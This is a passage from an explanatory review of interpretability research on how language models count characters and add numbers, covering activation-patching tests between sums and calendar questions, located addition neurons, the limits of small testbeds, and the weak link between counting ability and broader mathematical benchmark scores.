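The first premise is well supported for counting characters in a line, where changing the position on the curve changes the line break. There is less evidence for other counts. The second premise holds for addition in several mid-sized models, though pure waves explain little of how Gemma 4 adds.

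Even if both premises were true of every model, the conclusion wouldn't follow without the further assumption that similar curves come from the same mechanism. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because the work on line breaks showed that packing any ordered quantity efficiently into a few dimensions produces a rippled curve. Gurnee and colleagues point out that colours arranged by hue and dates arranged through the year have similar shapes inside models, but this doesn't show that a model adds numbers with its colour mechanism.

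The curves also differ in detail. The periods in the curves for addition come from writing numbers in base 10, while the slow loop in open models' line-length curves spans about the length of the longest line. The same model can have an orderly code for one quantity but not another, as Bassi and Tomar found with indentation and the magnitudes of numbers in text.

Counting and addition also seem to happen in different parts of the network. Claude's attention heads count the characters and compare the total with the line width, and MLPs contribute little to the count. When a model adds two numbers, MLPs do most of the combining. This comparison is between different models, so it isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the argument.

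Two curves can also have the same shape but lie in different directions, in which case a component that reads one can't read the other. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the same sums as text and as images and found the directions that controlled the answer in each case. Using the text directions on images, or the reverse, had only 53.2% of the normal effect. After they rotated and rescaled one set to fit the other, this rose to 91.4%. A method that compares only shapes would have missed the difference. If one model can have two partly separate codes for the same sum, a resemblance between its codes for line length and addition is very weak evidence that it uses the same code for both.

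### What would show sharing

Better evidence could come from four kinds of test:

- A probe trained on one task reads or steers the other without retraining.
- Copying a number from one task into the other changes the answer by the predicted amount.
- Removing the same attention heads or neurons harms both tasks and leaves unrelated ones alone.
- Training on one task improves the other.

The most convincing example of such sharing is between addition and calendar calculations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" Although the model represents months on a circle, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle.

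They showed this by copying activations between sums and calendar questions, in both directions. At layer 18, they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a months question into a sum made the model write 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never wrote a month. Probes trained on addition could also steer the calendar answers, although the changes had to be ten times the natural size.

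Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28. The circle of months appeared at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum, so inferring the method from the circle would have led to the wrong conclusion.

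*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which compares neurons for arithmetic across equations, word problems and code in three Llama 3 models, offers weaker evidence of the same kind. According to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), copying these neurons' activity from a successful run in one format into a failed run in another fixed over 97% of addition and subtraction errors when both runs had the same numbers. Because the two runs then also had the same answer, the copied activity may simply have contained it.

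No published study appears to have run these tests between a counting task and arithmetic. Dai and Fan come closest. In six open models, they rotated the period-10 wave at the end of a counting prompt by one to nine steps, as if the count had gone up. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model and never to the predicted number. This suggests the models don't use that wave to produce their counts. However, Dai and Fan rotated the wave in the last layer, and Llama's addition happens around the middle of the network, so a wave in an earlier layer could still matter.

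Dai and Fan found that the same set of directions near the end of the network carries the answer whether the model has counted items, copied a number or looked one up in a list. The model chooses its output token from these directions, so any task with a numerical answer has to use them. Copying activations between two tasks in the last layers will therefore succeed even if the tasks have nothing else in common. The calendar result avoids this problem because the model output the copied sum as the name of a month.

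Training experiments give little support to the shared-mechanism argument. Training Llama towards a neater helix improved its line breaks but slightly lowered its score on school mathematics. Teaching it syllables through phonetic spellings also lowered that score slightly. Neither experiment aimed to improve arithmetic, and general damage from fine-tuning could have hidden a small benefit.

A direct test of whether counting and addition use the same code for totals could use Llama 3.1 8B, where the addition neurons have been located. Researchers would ask the model to count 14 identical items, then copy its layer-18 activations into a calendar question about months. If the code is the same, the model should answer "February". They could then remove the 28 addition neurons and see whether the model can still count. The two experiments might well have different results, because both tasks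 could share a code for totals even if only addition needs those neurons.

### Limits of the testbeds

Most of these experiments cover a small range of numbers, which can hide part of a mechanism. The letter counts went from 1 to 3, the fruit lists from 1 to 9 and the sums mostly up to 99 or 198. When Feucht and colleagues copied a total from a months question, the model sometimes wrote 114 instead of 14, perhaps because sums of months never reach 100 and the model leaves the hundreds undefined. A test with only small answers would not have revealed this.

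The experiments on words are nearly all in English, where spelling is an unusually bad guide to pronunciation. A model of Spanish or Finnish could get most syllable counts right from letters alone. The syllable results may therefore reflect English spelling more than any general ability to count.

Model size also matters. Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, and most of the models studied here have fewer than 10 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 had much less trouble with mixed notation than the small models did, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it represents numbers the same way.

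Many of the tests also require an answer in one forward pass, whereas current models often reason in writing first, and the two processes may have little in common. In Shan and colleagues' experiments on counting records, Qwen gave the right total 97% of the time after listing the records. Blanking out the original records once the list was written made no difference, but blanking out the list cut accuracy to 1%. Qwen got the total from its written list, so a study of how it counts internally would explain little about this answer.

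Finally, researchers tend to choose tasks that models do well. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only sums that the model got right, and Juan and colleagues used only sums that Gemma solved in both text and images. This is sensible for explaining how a model succeeds, but it means that the neat mechanisms come from a favourable sample. A model may have a clean method for adding 27 and 35 but use unreliable shortcuts for larger numbers.

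Gurnee and colleagues defend this choice. They recommend starting with tasks that a model meets often in training and performs consistently, because they expect the mechanisms to be clearer there. Counting also has exact labels, so a program can generate thousands of texts with known counts. Researchers can then predict that an intervention will change the model's answer to 14, rather than just to a larger number. Few other abilities allow such precise tests. For example, it is hard to specify how much more convincing an argument should become when researchers add a vector to the model's activations.

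This is a good reason to study counting, but it doesn't make the results general. The method carries over most safely. Researchers can separately vary quantities that normally go together, check that a code is causal, and then test it on another task. Whether a particular curve or set of heads carries over has to be tested separately, and the calendar experiment shows that such a test is possible.

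### Counting errors and mathematical ability

Miscounting the letters in "blueberry" is weak evidence that a model can't do mathematics. The error may come from tokens that hide the word's spelling, a habit of answering "1", or a count that has become imprecise, and none of these has much to do with following a proof. Most mathematical work also involves writing down intermediate results, which a model can reread.

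Dai and Fan measured models' counting capacity, meaning how far they can count identical items, and compared it with their scores on standard tests. Its correlation with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in mathematics and many other subjects, was only 0.24. Newer models can get worse at counting while they improve at harder problems. The counting capacity of Claude Opus fell sharply after version 4.6, while its scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grid puzzles. From Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3, counting capacity fell from 73 to 54, while the ARC-AGI-2 score more than quadrupled.

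Dai and Fan suggest that counting may measure how well a model keeps track of a long task more than how well it reasons about numbers. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could count only about two-thirds as far when it also had to follow a chain of references, although it followed the chain correctly every time. The same chain made little difference to how far Gemini 3.7 Flash could count.
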